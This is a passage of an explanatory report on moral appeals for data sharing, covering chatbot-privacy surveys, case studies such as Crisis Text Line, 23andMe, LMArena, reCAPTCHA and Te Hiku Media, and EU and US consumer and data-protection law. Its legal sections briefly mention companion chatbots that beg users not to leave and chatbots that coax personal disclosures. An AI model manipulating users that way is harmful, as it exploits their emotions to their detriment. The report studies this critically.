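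People may know that chatbots train on their conversations without understanding how. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), one participant said they didn't know enough about training "to make an informed decision". Others weren't sure whether their chats would train only their own copy of the chatbot or a model that everybody uses. Someone who believes their chats train only their own copy would read "help improve the model" as a promise of better answers for themselves. Of the participants who were considering a training opt-out, only 14 per cent had used one in earlier emotional conversations.

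Some people contribute without meaningfully agreeing to. Interviewees for *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) said that many contributors don't know about AI training and would refuse if they did. One interviewee objected to having her continued work treated as consent.

### What they share, and with whom

People seem to be less careful with chatbots than they say they are. *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen) surveyed 267 mostly young, well-educated American users, who rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 2.2 out of 5. Seventy per cent were hesitant to share medical information. Yet *'AI is from the devil.' Behaviors and Concerns Toward Personal Data Sharing* (Zufferey, Abdelwahab Gaballah and colleagues, 2025) found that users often told chatbots about their health, lifestyle and opinions, though they rarely shared passwords or details that identified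 them.

The two surveys had different respondents, but *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found the same tension within one sample. Of 300 American ChatGPT users, 82 per cent called conversations with chatbots sensitive or highly sensitive, and 47 per cent had used ChatGPT for health or wellness advice.

Tran and colleagues also asked who should be able to obtain these conversations, and for what purpose. Each participant rated 30 short scenarios. The researchers randomly varied the recipient, such as a hospital, a university researcher, a charity, an insurer or a big technology company. They also varied the purpose, such as training future models, studying the risks of AI or personalising advertisements.

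On average, participants rated the scenarios 38 out of 100 for appropriateness. Neither the recipient nor the purpose made a detectable difference to the ratings. Ratings were about four points lower when users hadn't known about the data collection than when they had been asked for consent. Scenarios in which users were only informed scored about as well as those in which they were asked.

These results suggest that a good cause doesn't make people more comfortable sharing their chats, but seven details changed from one scenario to the next, so participants may have stopped reading closely. They also didn't distinguish conversations about their health from conversations about their job, which is unlikely to be their considered opinion.

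People reacted very differently when a particular project asked for their data. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, 188 of 205 participants agreed to donate their conversations about Swiss ballot initiatives to train an open-source model. The researchers asked what had mattered most and received 120 written answers. About 22 per cent mentioned improving AI, 18 per cent supporting democracy and 17 per cent helping research. Another 17 per cent said the data wasn't personal, which explains only why they didn't mind donating it.

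Of the 102 participants who could restrict how the project used their data, 68 per cent allowed only academic research. A user who wants to help improve AI may therefore not want to help a company improve its product.

The researchers warn that the high rate of agreement may partly reflect social pressure, because they presented the study as academic research in support of Swiss democracy. They recruited about half the participants through personal contacts, university networks and LinkedIn, but people from a paid panel agreed just as often.

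### Motives that sound good

All these surveys depend on people knowing their motives and being willing to admit them. In Skatova and Goulding's questionnaire, the statement about wanting praise had the lowest average score, 1.9 out of 5. The one about relieving guilt averaged 2.1, although the same researchers cite experiments in which guilt made people more helpful. Some participants may not have noticed such motives in themselves or may not have wanted to admit them.

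If a survey had asked the reluctant donors near Chicago why they gave to door-to-door fundraisers, most would probably have said that they wanted to help, and few that they felt unable to say no. A company that asks users why they shared their chats could get equally reassuring answers.

Surveys also miss many of the people who object most. The Dutch findings cover only refusers who agreed to fill in a questionnaire. About a fifth of Skatova and Goulding's participants dropped out after the question about donating, and those unwilling to donate were slightly more likely to drop out.

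Trust has somewhat better support than most of the motives here, because researchers have linked it to behaviour. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) reports that when Keusch and colleagues asked German Facebook users to donate data, those who trusted researchers were more willing to donate it and more likely to succeed in donating it.

### Who pays for a misleading appeal

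If moral appeals mostly persuade people who take their duties seriously, misleading appeals mostly harm those people. Suppose a company has 1,000 users, of whom 300 feel a strong duty to help others. When it makes a neutral request, 60 of the 300 share their chats, and so do 140 of the other 700. The company then falsely claims that sharing will help patients. This raises the number who share to 90 among the 300 but leaves it at 140 among the 700. All 30 people who gave up some privacy because of the lie come from the more dutiful group. The other 700 lose nothing by ignoring the lie, and may get a better product.

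Skatova and Goulding found no significant link between the duty scale and conscientiousness, which psychologists use to mean a personality trait close to being organised and reliable. People with a stronger sense of duty were somewhat more empathetic and agreeable. They were also more inclined to help when someone asked, which makes them especially easy to exploit with a request.

The surveys show that people with a stronger sense of duty are more willing to contribute, but not that a moral appeal is more likely to change their minds. The most dutiful might agree to a neutral request anyway, so the appeal would mainly affect people with a moderate sense of duty. Researchers could test this by measuring users' sense of duty and, some weeks later, randomly showing them either a neutral request or a moral appeal.

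An appeal can be fair even if the burden falls unevenly. Blood donors accept a burden that other people avoid, and many are glad to, whether or not they have a duty to donate. Their blood does reach patients, however, whereas someone who shares chats because of a false claim takes on a burden without achieving what they meant to. Dutiful people also tended to care more about the purpose of a donation, so lying about it violates one of the conditions on which they agreed.

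Sharing data may be unusually risky for some of those who agree to it. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), researchers invited users of Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, to donate their chat logs. The 237 who donated tended to disclose more about themselves and to have lower wellbeing than those who didn't. The researchers let them remove sensitive passages first. A company that used a misleading appeal to get the same people's unedited chats would take more personal information from them than from most users.

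## Cases in which contributions were later put to other uses

An appeal can be fair on the day someone agrees to it and look quite different years later, because by then the organisation may have run short of money, found a new customer or changed hands. Other appeals were misleading from the start. People who feel cheated have little reason to distinguish between these cases, but at least three different faults are possible:

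- A *false* statement was untrue when the organisation made it.
- An *overtaken* statement was true at the time, but things later changed so that it no longer described what happened to people's contributions.
- An *incomplete* statement was true, but left out what the organisation itself stood to gain.

Suppose the invented health chatbot tells users that their chats will help researchers study diabetes. The statement is false if no researcher will ever see the chats. It is overtaken by later events if researchers do study them, but three years later the company also decides to sell them to an insurer. It is incomplete if the company always meant to supply the insurer and mentioned only the researchers. The company could have fixed the incomplete statement by mentioning the insurer. In the overtaken case, it had no planned sale to disclose when it asked, so it would have had to rule out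 such sales in advance or go back to users before selling, much as Anthropic went back to Claude users in 2025.

Promises are harder to classify because they concern the future. It seems fairest to call a promise false if the organisation never meant to keep it, and overtaken if the organisation later changed its mind.

Most of the cases below are well known because something went wrong or somebody complained. Organisations that use contributions as they said they would rarely make the news, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often contributions are put to unexpected uses.

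### "Never ever ever"

Crisis Text Line is an American nonprofit whose trained volunteers answer text messages from people in distress. From February 2016 to July 2017 it invited researchers to apply for access to anonymised conversations. In its FAQ, it answered "Are you selling this?" with "Nope. Heck no. Not gonna happen." and ruled out commercial use with "Never ever ever." In *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”*, Reierson (2024), a former volunteer, quotes this wording from a web archive.

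The organisation made that promise to researchers, not to the texters whose words it was sharing. Texters got a link to the terms of service, which, according to Reierson, gave Crisis Text Line broad control of the data for any purpose. The promise was therefore much stronger than the terms. Few people in a crisis would have read either, but a volunteer who looked up the organisation's policy could reasonably have relied on the promise.

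Texters described some of the worst moments of their lives, and unpaid volunteers replied. By early 2025 the collection contained nearly 10 million conversations. It benefited other texters, because the organisation used past conversations to train its volunteers and to identify new messages from people at high risk of suicide. Researchers also benefited. The dispute is about a further beneficiary, Loris.ai, a company that made customer-service software.

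| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2016 | Crisis Text Line's website rules out commercial use |
| By 29 July 2017 | The organisation has taken the promise down and closed applications from researchers |
| November 2017 | Loris.ai comes into existence, with the same chief executive as Crisis Text Line |
| January 2018 | Loris obtains a licence to use the anonymised conversations |
| Early 2020 | Loris uses the data for the last time, according to Crisis Text Line |
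| 28 January 2022 | Politico reports on the arrangement |
| 31 January 2022 | Crisis Text Line announces that it has stopped sharing data and has asked Loris to delete what it received |

Crisis Text Line disclosed its stake in Loris. On its *Data Philosophy* page, from about 2019, it said that it owned "a large chunk of the company" and hoped for a steady income from it. But someone who had read the earlier promise had no reason to go back and look for an exception.

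The technology researcher danah boyd, one of the directors who approved the arrangement, writes in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022) that the board had turned down groups that wanted to buy the data outright, and that some directors saw a share in Loris as a way to pay for the service. But boyd voted in favour for another reason, hoping that if Loris taught more people to calm others down, fewer would need a crisis line. With hindsight, boyd would have voted against it.

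The same essay makes an unusual appeal to community. Texters may not come to the service to help the next person in need, boyd writes, but in effect their conversations do help. This is a good reason to train volunteers on old conversations, since the next texter benefits directly, but a much weaker reason to give the conversations to a customer-service company. In both cases the organisation also decided on texters' behalf that they were people who would want to help. By boyd's own account, texters weren't consenting to be studied, and nobody would read the terms that permitted it.

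The objections on record come mostly from volunteers and outsiders, perhaps because people who once texted a suicide line don't want to say so in public. Reierson objected that his words were in the data and that volunteers had never given informed consent to research. A petition, *Ask Crisis Text Line to stop monetizing conversations as data*, said the organisation had a financial interest in the commercial use of the conversations.

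Crisis Text Line gave in within three days, accepting in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* that its community didn't want any data to go to Loris, "even though the data is handled securely". *Response From Crisis Text Line* (Trujillo, 2025), a later and fuller defence by its chief executive, says that Loris did not exist until months after the research programme ended, that the relationship was public, that the data was anonymous, and that the nonprofit never made any money from it. It adds that volunteers had accepted a policy disclosing that researchers might receive anonymised data.

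The point about timing is the strongest, since it suggests that the promise was sincere when the organisation made it. The other points are less convincing. Anonymising the data reduces the risk to texters, but the promise also covered commercial use. The venture earned the nonprofit nothing, but it matters more that the nonprofit had hoped to earn money from it. Volunteers who read a policy that mentions researchers wouldn't expect a software company to use the data.

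The available evidence suggests that Crisis Text Line changed its plans after making the promise. The promise would have been false if the leadership was already planning a commercial venture while "Never ever ever" was on the website, and Reierson has called for internal documents that could settle this. Eysenbach (2025), in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*, suggests that the "cardinal mistake" may have been to rule out commercial sharing and then change course, assuming that people who were happy to help researchers would also be happy to help a company. Eysenbach edits the journal that published a paper about the research programme, and still defends that paper's guidelines.

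Ending the arrangement couldn't fully reverse it. Loris had used the conversations to develop AI systems, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*, and deleting a conversation doesn't remove what software has learned from it. In October 2025 the analytics company Contentsquare announced that it had finished buying Loris (Contentsquare, 2025).

Crisis Text Line no longer makes the old promise. Its *Privacy Policy* (2026) allows it to share non-identifying data with third parties "for any reason". Later uses of the data are unlikely to contradict such a broad statement, because it commits the organisation to so little. The policy does at least say this plainly in the summary at the top, where a texter who opens the link will see it.

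### A genetic database at auction

The genetic-testing company 23andMe asked customers to contribute to science. Its *Research Consent Document* stated that the purpose of the research was to make "new discoveries about genetics and other factors behind diseases and traits". Its *Surveys and Quick Questions* page told customers that their answers could "help uncover the genetic roots" of conditions such as Parkinson's disease.

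23andMe customers who agreed to take part in research let the company's researchers study their genetic data, their survey answers and which reports they had looked at on the website. If they had also let the company store their saliva, it could analyse the sample again later, for example by sequencing their whole genome.

The consent form stated that participants were unlikely to benefit directly, that drug companies might sponsor the research or take part in it, and that participants gave up any share of the profits. The request was therefore not incomplete in the sense used here.

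The form was less clear about what would happen if 23andMe changed owners. It mentioned a transfer of ownership only as something that might end a customer's participation. Customers had to read a separate privacy statement to learn that a buyer could acquire the data.

In March 2025, 23andMe filed for bankruptcy and put its customer data up for sale. The court appointed an ombudsman, Neil Richards, to assess the effect on customers' privacy. The Record's *23andMe privacy ombudsman recommends company obtains consent for sale of customer data* reports his finding that the company had made frequent public promises about privacy, most of them "far more visible" than the technical language about a change of control. The company had added the word "bankruptcy" to its privacy statement only in June 2022, and millions of customers hadn't logged in since. Richards recommended that customers give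 separate consent before the company sold their data, or at least before the buyer used it.

Customers wrote to Richards that they were worried about the sale and had struggled to delete their accounts or those of dead relatives. Between the bankruptcy filing and a congressional hearing in June, nearly 2 million of the 15 million people whose data 23andMe held asked the company to delete it. The sale also covered customers who had only bought a test, so not all of these people had responded to the appeal to science. Twenty-seven states sued to block the sale, according to U.S. Senate testimony (*Senate Hearing 119-200*).

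At the June hearing, 23andMe's interim chief executive would not commit to asking customers for consent. TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit created by the company's founder, Anne Wojcicki, outbid the drug company Regeneron and paid $305 million, according to *Regeneron Loses 23andMe Bid to TTAM Research Institute* (Schlingman, 2025). That is about $20 for each person in the database, although the price also covered the rest of the business.

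23andMe's best defence is that the purpose has not changed. The nonprofit now issues the *Research Consent Document* in its own name, with the same stated aim of making discoveries, and an appeal to science arguably suits it better than it suited the old company. Even a sale to Regeneron might have been consistent with the form participants were given, which mentioned drug companies.

But this outcome depended on who bid the most. *The precarious future of consumer genetic privacy* (Ram, Prince and colleagues, 2025) accepts that customers may be relieved that the data didn't go to different leadership, but warns that companies will sell genetic data again. Customers also could not keep the terms they had originally accepted. They could delete their data, but withdrawing consent to research kept it out of only those studies that began more than 30 days after the request.

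The case belongs with the statements that later events made outdated. The claim about science still held, but after the bankruptcy, customers who had read the public promises had an outdated understanding of who would hold their data and what would protect it.

23andMe's form told participants that there was "a very small risk" of somebody getting hold of their personal information in a breach. In 2023 a breach exposed information about nearly 7 million people, according to *23andMe successor settles with California for $6 million over cybersecurity failings* (Smalley, 2026). California alleges that the company had failed to protect the data. *Attorney General Bonta Secures $6 Million Settlement in 23andMe Litigation* (California Attorney General, 2026) announced a settlement in October 2026 that still needs a court's approval and would resolve the allegations without proving them. If the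 allegations are true, and 23andMe was already describing the risk as very small at the time of the alleged failures, the statement was false when the company made it.

### Votes for a research project that became a company

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a website run by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks the models by these votes. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site, described it in a March 2024 post as an open-source project with a mission "to advance LLM [large language model] development and understanding" through evaluations by the community. This description appeals to both science and community.

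By then visitors had cast more than 800,000 votes on over 90 models. In return they could try leading models and see which ones other people preferred. Many developers, including OpenAI, also used the site to test new models before releasing them, according to Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*.

In April 2025 the founders announced that they were forming a company, Arena Intelligence Inc. They said they needed resources to improve the site and would keep it neutral, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025). The company, now called LMArena, then raised $100 million from investors. The project had been funded by grants and donations, and was later valued at $1.7 billion, according to *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*.

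LMArena's appeal to users barely changed after it became a company. In a post introducing the company, it told visitors that their preferences had already affected how developers train models and which ones they release, and that everyone should be able "to contribute to AI progress". The claim about influence is probably true, but a vote now also adds to the value of a company in which the voter has no share.

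The founders responded to worries about the change by saying that LMArena would stay true to its original mission and that its ranking would "never be biased" for or against any developer. In April 2025 a group of competitors disputed its neutrality in a paper alleging that the site's partnerships with companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had helped those companies. However, LMArena has a good defence against the charge that it changed the use of votes, since they still help rank models, as they did in 2023. The founders also announced the company openly, so anyone who disliked it could stop voting.

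The description of the site as a research project was accurate for votes cast before April 2025, but it later became outdated. This is a mild example, because the votes were still used in the same way after the organisation changed. People may still care about the change. In the Dutch Lifelines survey, participants rated the biobank becoming a for-profit organisation as the strongest reason to leave. Early voters also can't take back their contribution to the ranking's fame, which is much of what investors were paying for.

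A limited search found no record of what voters thought, which doesn't show that they approved. A protest by contributors also doesn't prove that an organisation misled them. In June 2025 the nonprofit iNaturalist, whose users share and identify photographs of wildlife, announced a $1.5 million grant from Google's philanthropic arm to develop generative AI tools. Scientific American reported that the news "didn't go over well". In a forum thread called *What is this*, iNaturalist apologised for its poor communication and said Google would get nothing in return except some of the glow of supporting the project. Users had reason to complain about how they heard the news, and some may dislike generative AI on principle. But if what iNaturalist said is true, Google's money alone doesn't show that iNaturalist put their photographs to a new use.

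### From old books to house numbers

Many websites keep out spam by asking visitors to pass a CAPTCHA, a test that is easier for people than for computer programs. In 2007 a team at Carnegie Mellon University put this effort to use with a system called reCAPTCHA. It showed people words from scanned books that software had failed to read, and their answers helped turn the scans into searchable text. That December, the American Historical Association told its readers that the books would be free to read through the Internet Archive, a digital library.

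In 2009 the project still described its work as cooperation, telling The Christian Science Monitor that it could get "literally millions of people on the Internet to work together" (*reCaptcha*, 2009). The newspaper added that users might not know they were helping.

People were solving about 60 million CAPTCHAs of all kinds every day in 2007, according to the American Historical Association. If each took ten seconds, that was roughly 167,000 hours of effort a day. The benefits included free books for readers and free spam protection for websites.

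Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009 and announced that it would use the technology to protect its own products and improve its scanning of books and newspapers, as eWeek's *How Google reCAPTCHA Buy Buoys Google Book Search* reports. By 2013 reCAPTCHA also had users reading street addresses. In *Easy on humans*, a later page for website owners, Google said that solving CAPTCHAs helped to "preserve books, improve maps, and solve hard AI problems", and listed among reCAPTCHA's advantages that it applied human effort "to benefit people everywhere".

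Some users noticed that the task had changed. In CogDogBlog's *recaptcha all the books* (2013), a blogger who had been shown street addresses instead of text from books joked that all the books must have been digitised by now and that the website needed changing. If Google was still telling people they were helping to digitise books when they were reading house numbers, that statement had become false for everyone who saw it after the change. An organisation that changes its plans can therefore wrong both the people who have already contributed and the people it keeps asking in the old words.

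Google's later description avoids this problem because it mentions maps and the datasets used to train AI. However, the phrase "people everywhere" is incomplete. Better maps and better-trained AI do benefit many people, but they also benefit Google, which owns the maps and much of the AI. Anthropic's claim to use data solely to make Claude better for everyone has a similar omission.

The fault with reCAPTCHA differs from the one at 23andMe, which kept people's contributions for years and then sold them. The Internet Archive had already used the words people typed for it in 2008 by the time Google took over reCAPTCHA. Google then changed what it asked later users to do, and it should have told them at that point who would benefit.

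Google can reply that people had to prove they were human anyway, so the useful work took almost no extra effort. Websites got the service free. Google also pointed out that turning scans into text helps people with impaired vision, and it disclosed on a public page that it was building datasets. This is a reasonable defence of the practice but a weaker defence of the wording, because if the benefits to other people were so large and the extra effort so small, Google could have mentioned its own benefit and lost very little goodwill.

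reCAPTCHA's appeal to help digitize old books hardly affected how many people contributed, since users had to pass the test to reach the page they wanted. It could only affect how they felt about the task. Some people buying concert tickets enjoyed the idea that they were helping to rescue old books. That feeling was justified in 2008, but a user who felt the same about transcribing a house number in 2013 was giving Google free help.

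### Recordings with the community's terms attached

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wanted software that could transcribe te reo Māori, the Māori language. 1619 Education explains that technology companies tend to build such tools only for languages with enough speakers to be profitable, so people who depend on the tools may end up using a dominant language instead.

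The broadcaster Te Hiku Media asked Māori speakers to read phrases aloud. One contributor, Te Mihinga Komen, remembered the offer as "We look after it, but you still own your audio" (Todd, 2022, *Chicken-and-egg problem*). Te Hiku described itself as *kaitiaki*, or guardian, of the recordings and set out the terms in its Kaitiakitanga License. The version for its recording app allows it to use recordings to improve its own services and speech models, but only for purposes that fit the licence's values and the "revitalisation, preservation, and promotion of te reo Māori".

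The broadcaster first explained the project to elders and recorded their voices, then opened it to everyone. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and provided over 300 hours of speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. Komen alone recorded 4,000 phrases.

The resulting system transcribes te reo Māori with 92 per cent accuracy and speech that mixes it with English with 82 per cent accuracy, according to Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026). The appeal named Māori speakers as the beneficiaries, and they now have a tool they lacked before. Te Hiku also gains, and contributors can see this in the licence, which mentions Te Hiku's services and models. The request therefore seems neither false nor incomplete.

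The rapid response was due to a prize as well as goodwill. Te Hiku offered $5,000 to the community group that submitted the most recordings. Dance troupes and canoe-racing teams competed for it, and Todd reports that the contest became heated. A team member who didn't want to be recorded may have felt guilty about letting the others down, so even a request on the community's own terms can put moral pressure on its members. Komen, though, gave trust as an important reason for taking part, because the promise of guardianship matched Māori values.

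Te Hiku Media restricts who can use its tools and data. Its *Papa Reo API* argues that opening them up would allow Māori to be "colonised digitally", since colonisation has left them less able than others to benefit from public goods. This restriction conflicts with the argument for a duty to take part in research, which requires results that everybody can use. But Te Hiku asked people to help their own language community rather than telling strangers they had a duty to help, and its appeal requires only that the community benefits. Giving the recordings to any company that wanted them might even have broken the promise made in that appeal.

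Keegan, a researcher who has developed a computer voice that speaks Māori, similarly decided against releasing it publicly and was discussing its future with three tribes. Keegan thinks the tribes, rather than the university, should be its guardians, Telkom University reports.

Te Hiku's contributors have less certainty than the word "guardian" suggests. The broadcaster calls its licence a "living license" that will "evolve as necessary", so it has kept the power to rewrite the terms, as 23andMe did with its privacy statement. But the licence names the purpose any new use should serve, so if Te Hiku licensed the recordings to a call-centre company, contributors could point to that purpose and ask how the deal would help te reo Māori.

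## Legal and professional rules on moral pressure

Te Hiku's contributors can point to a licence if they think the broadcaster has broken its promises. Most people who contribute to AI products have to rely on general privacy and consumer laws, and legislators wrote few of these with moral appeals in mind. As of December 2026, the laws of the European Union and the United States strictly regulate false statements and, in some circumstances, defaults, but they rarely cover true statements that make refusal feel wrong. Medical researchers and charities have clearer rules about pressure, but these don't bind AI companies.

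### Consent in European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires organisations to have a legal ground for using personal data. The best-known ground is consent, which must be a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of what the person wants.

- Consent is freely given if the person has a real choice and can refuse without suffering for it. Guilt could in principle make a choice less free, but the regulation's own examples concern imbalances of power and services that people can't get without agreeing.
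- It is specific if it covers a stated purpose. "To improve our models" may be too vague, although the regulation's preamble lets people consent to whole areas of scientific research.
- It is informed if the person knows at least who will use the data and what for.
- It is unambiguous if the person does something to express it. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2019 in a case about Planet49, a company that ran online lotteries.

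A company doesn't need consent if it can rely on another legal ground. *Legitimate interest* lets it use data it needs for its own purposes, unless people's rights outweigh its interest. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, accepted that developers can sometimes rely on this ground to train AI models. Users then have a right to object, and the company must tell them about this right "clearly and separately from any other information".

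A switch that is on by default can't establish consent, but it may be a lawful way to let people object. Oddly, this means a company that asks for permission has to meet a stricter standard than one that never asks. The Decoder's complaint about the preselected toggle in Claude's 2025 pop-up is decisive only if Anthropic was relying on consent.

Health data gets more protection. A company can't justify using it on the basis of legitimate interest alone, and will usually need explicit consent. This is a serious obstacle for the hypothetical health chatbot and a smaller one for any assistant whose users mention their illnesses.

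These rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR, the cookie rules, the Data Act and the AI Act (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The member states announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026, *Digital rulebook*). They want to let companies train AI on personal data on the ground of legitimate interest, with a right to object (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Rudl calls this legal basis shaky. The member states would also allow training on sensitive data under new safeguards (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

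The same position would bar websites from asking about cookies again for four months after someone has accepted or refused them. This limit would not cover requests to train on chats. The European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027, and the institutions must then agree on a common text, so the GDPR's rules on consent and legitimate interest remain unchanged for now.

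### Emotional steering

The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 03/2022 on Deceptive design patterns in social media platform interfaces* (2023) describe *emotional steering*, in which a company presents information so positively that users feel good or safe, or so negatively that they feel scared or guilty. The board's press release, reproduced by CR-online (2022), groups emotional steering with visual nudges under the heading "stirring".

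One of the board's examples closely resembles an appeal to community. An imaginary social network asks users to share their location. It teasingly calls those who hold back lone wolves and tells them that sharing and connecting with others helps make the world a better place.

The GDPR's requirement to process data fairly is the legal basis for objecting to moral pressure. *The EDPB sheds light on the use of dark patterns*, the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the European Data Protection Board's 2022 draft guidelines, quotes the board's view that influencing decisions by "providing biased information" is generally unfair. "Help improve the model" is both imperative and motivational, and the board also warned in the draft that language of either kind can influence users illegitimately, especially children.

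The GDPR requires fairness whatever legal ground a company relies on, so the fairness requirement is the part of the law most likely to apply to the wording on an opt-out switch. But the European Data Protection Board's guidelines aren't binding, and the board addressed them to social networks. A court would also have to decide when warm wording counts as steering, which would be easier to show for a message that teases people as lone wolves than for the phrase "for everyone".

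### Consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids traders from misleading consumers or using aggressive practices on them. One aggressive practice is undue influence, which the directive defines as exploiting a position of power to apply pressure that "significantly limits" a consumer's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission's 2021 guidance gives confirmshaming as an example of what could qualify.

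The directive also lists practices that are always unfair. One is telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they don't buy, even when the claim is true. This ban covers only sales, so a chatbot could still make a similar appeal to guilt when asking for data. The list also forbids traders to give the false impression that they aren't acting for business purposes, which could apply to a company that presented its product development as a charitable research project.

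Most of the directive's rules apply only if a practice affects a *transactional decision*, such as whether to buy something, keep it or exercise a contractual right. A decision to let a company train on chats might count, because users of free services in effect exchange their data for the service, but a company could contest this.

The Digital Services Act more directly bans online platforms from designing an interface in a way that "deceives or manipulates" users. The ban has applied to all but the smallest platforms since February 2024. It has two large gaps. It covers services that spread users' content to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces, but not a private conversation with an assistant. It also excludes practices that the GDPR or the 2005 directive already covers. Even on X, where Grok is part of a social network, the GDPR would probably govern a switch controlling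 personal data. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* points out that EU law has no official definition of a dark pattern outside online platforms.

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) to fill these gaps. It would repeal the 2005 directive and carry over its rules into a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Article 10 would forbid any trader to run an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", as quoted in the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). This ban would cover an AI assistant's settings menu and pop-ups, and presumably its chat window.

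The proposal also contains a blacklist of ten dark patterns. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, lists fake notifications, deliberately complicated refusals and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, also lists false claims of low stock and pre-ticked extras. None of these involves guilt, so a regulator relying on them could stop a company from asking repeatedly, but could not stop it from shaming users in a single request. To stop that, it would need the general ban or the older rule on undue influence. The Commission could add confirmshaming to the blacklist later without a new law.

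According to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, the proposal also clarifies that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. A companion chatbot that begged a user not to leave, like those De Freitas and colleagues tested, would therefore be trying to influence a decision that the law protects.

The proposal is less certain to protect people at bad moments. Sibony and colleagues welcome its recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from age or disability. But the circumstances must be "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", a demanding test. Domínguez de Olazábal, whose organisation campaigns for digital rights, objects that exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can change how someone responds to pressure. If a chatbot asks for medical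 data, a parent whose child is seriously ill might meet the test, but one who is only tired and anxious might not.

Her main complaint is that users still have to protect themselves. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn off attention-maximising features by default, but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models. Companies would instead have to let users turn these features off, much as AI developers already let users opt out of having their data used for training.

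Under the proposal, the Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover for widespread infringements. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on it, and its rules would apply only 12 months after it enters into force, so they could not realistically take effect before 2028.

### The AI Act's threshold of harm

The AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. Its Article 5 covers AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". To fall under the ban, the technique must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. That decision must cause "significant harm" or be reasonably likely to. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

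A label a designer typed into a settings menu isn't a technique used by an AI system, so the ban could apply only to appeals that a chatbot makes itself. The harm condition would also be hard to meet, as Zhan and colleagues' reciprocal chatbots show. These chatbots were certainly purposeful, and in a commercial product their promises of confidentiality could well be deceptive. But most people who told them an age or a hobby suffered no significant harm. A regulator would have a better case against a companion app that guilted users into describing abuse and then exposed what they said.

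The law firm Goodwin (2025) observes that chatbots face few obligations under the Act unless they are explicitly manipulative. The Commission's Omnibus proposals of November 2025 left the ban on manipulation as it was.

### Rules for organisations that collect data as a gift

The EU also has a law on data donation, the Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023. Under the Act, an organisation can register as a recognised *data altruism* organisation if it collects data that people share voluntarily for purposes such as healthcare or scientific research. The organisation must operate on a not-for-profit basis and be legally independent of any for-profit business.

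A registered organisation may use data only for the general-interest objectives the person agreed to, must make consent easy to withdraw, and may not use "misleading marketing practices" to get people to contribute. If Crisis Text Line had been a registered European organisation collecting conversations in this way, licensing them to a customer-service company would have been very hard to defend.

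Registration is voluntary, and a company that sells an AI assistant wouldn't qualify. Such a company can therefore describe data sharing as donation without taking on any of these duties, unless it claims the official title. The Digital Omnibus would repeal the Act and move a simplified version of these rules into the Data Act, but it too is still a proposal.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

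The FTC can act against a false appeal. If the invented company told users that their chats would help patients but used them only to sell advertising, the lie would matter to their decision. A true appeal that makes people feel guilty carries much less legal risk, because under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, emotional harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The FTC Act also doesn't cover most nonprofits, so the FTC would have had difficulty pursuing Crisis Text Line over its promise.

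Confirmshaming has nonetheless featured in an FTC settlement with Amazon. In September 2025 the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion over charges that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. Amazon must offer a clear way to decline, and can't use a button that reads "No, I don't want Free Shipping". The case rested partly on a law about online subscriptions, so it doesn't establish that the same button would be illegal in a request for data.

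The FTC can order a company to delete both the data and the models developed with it. In 2021 Everalbum, a photo-storage company, settled FTC charges that it had misled users about facial recognition and about deleting their photos. It had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. A similar order against an AI developer would require it to delete models trained on users' chats.

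The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The inquiry covers safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News ("FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents", October 2026).

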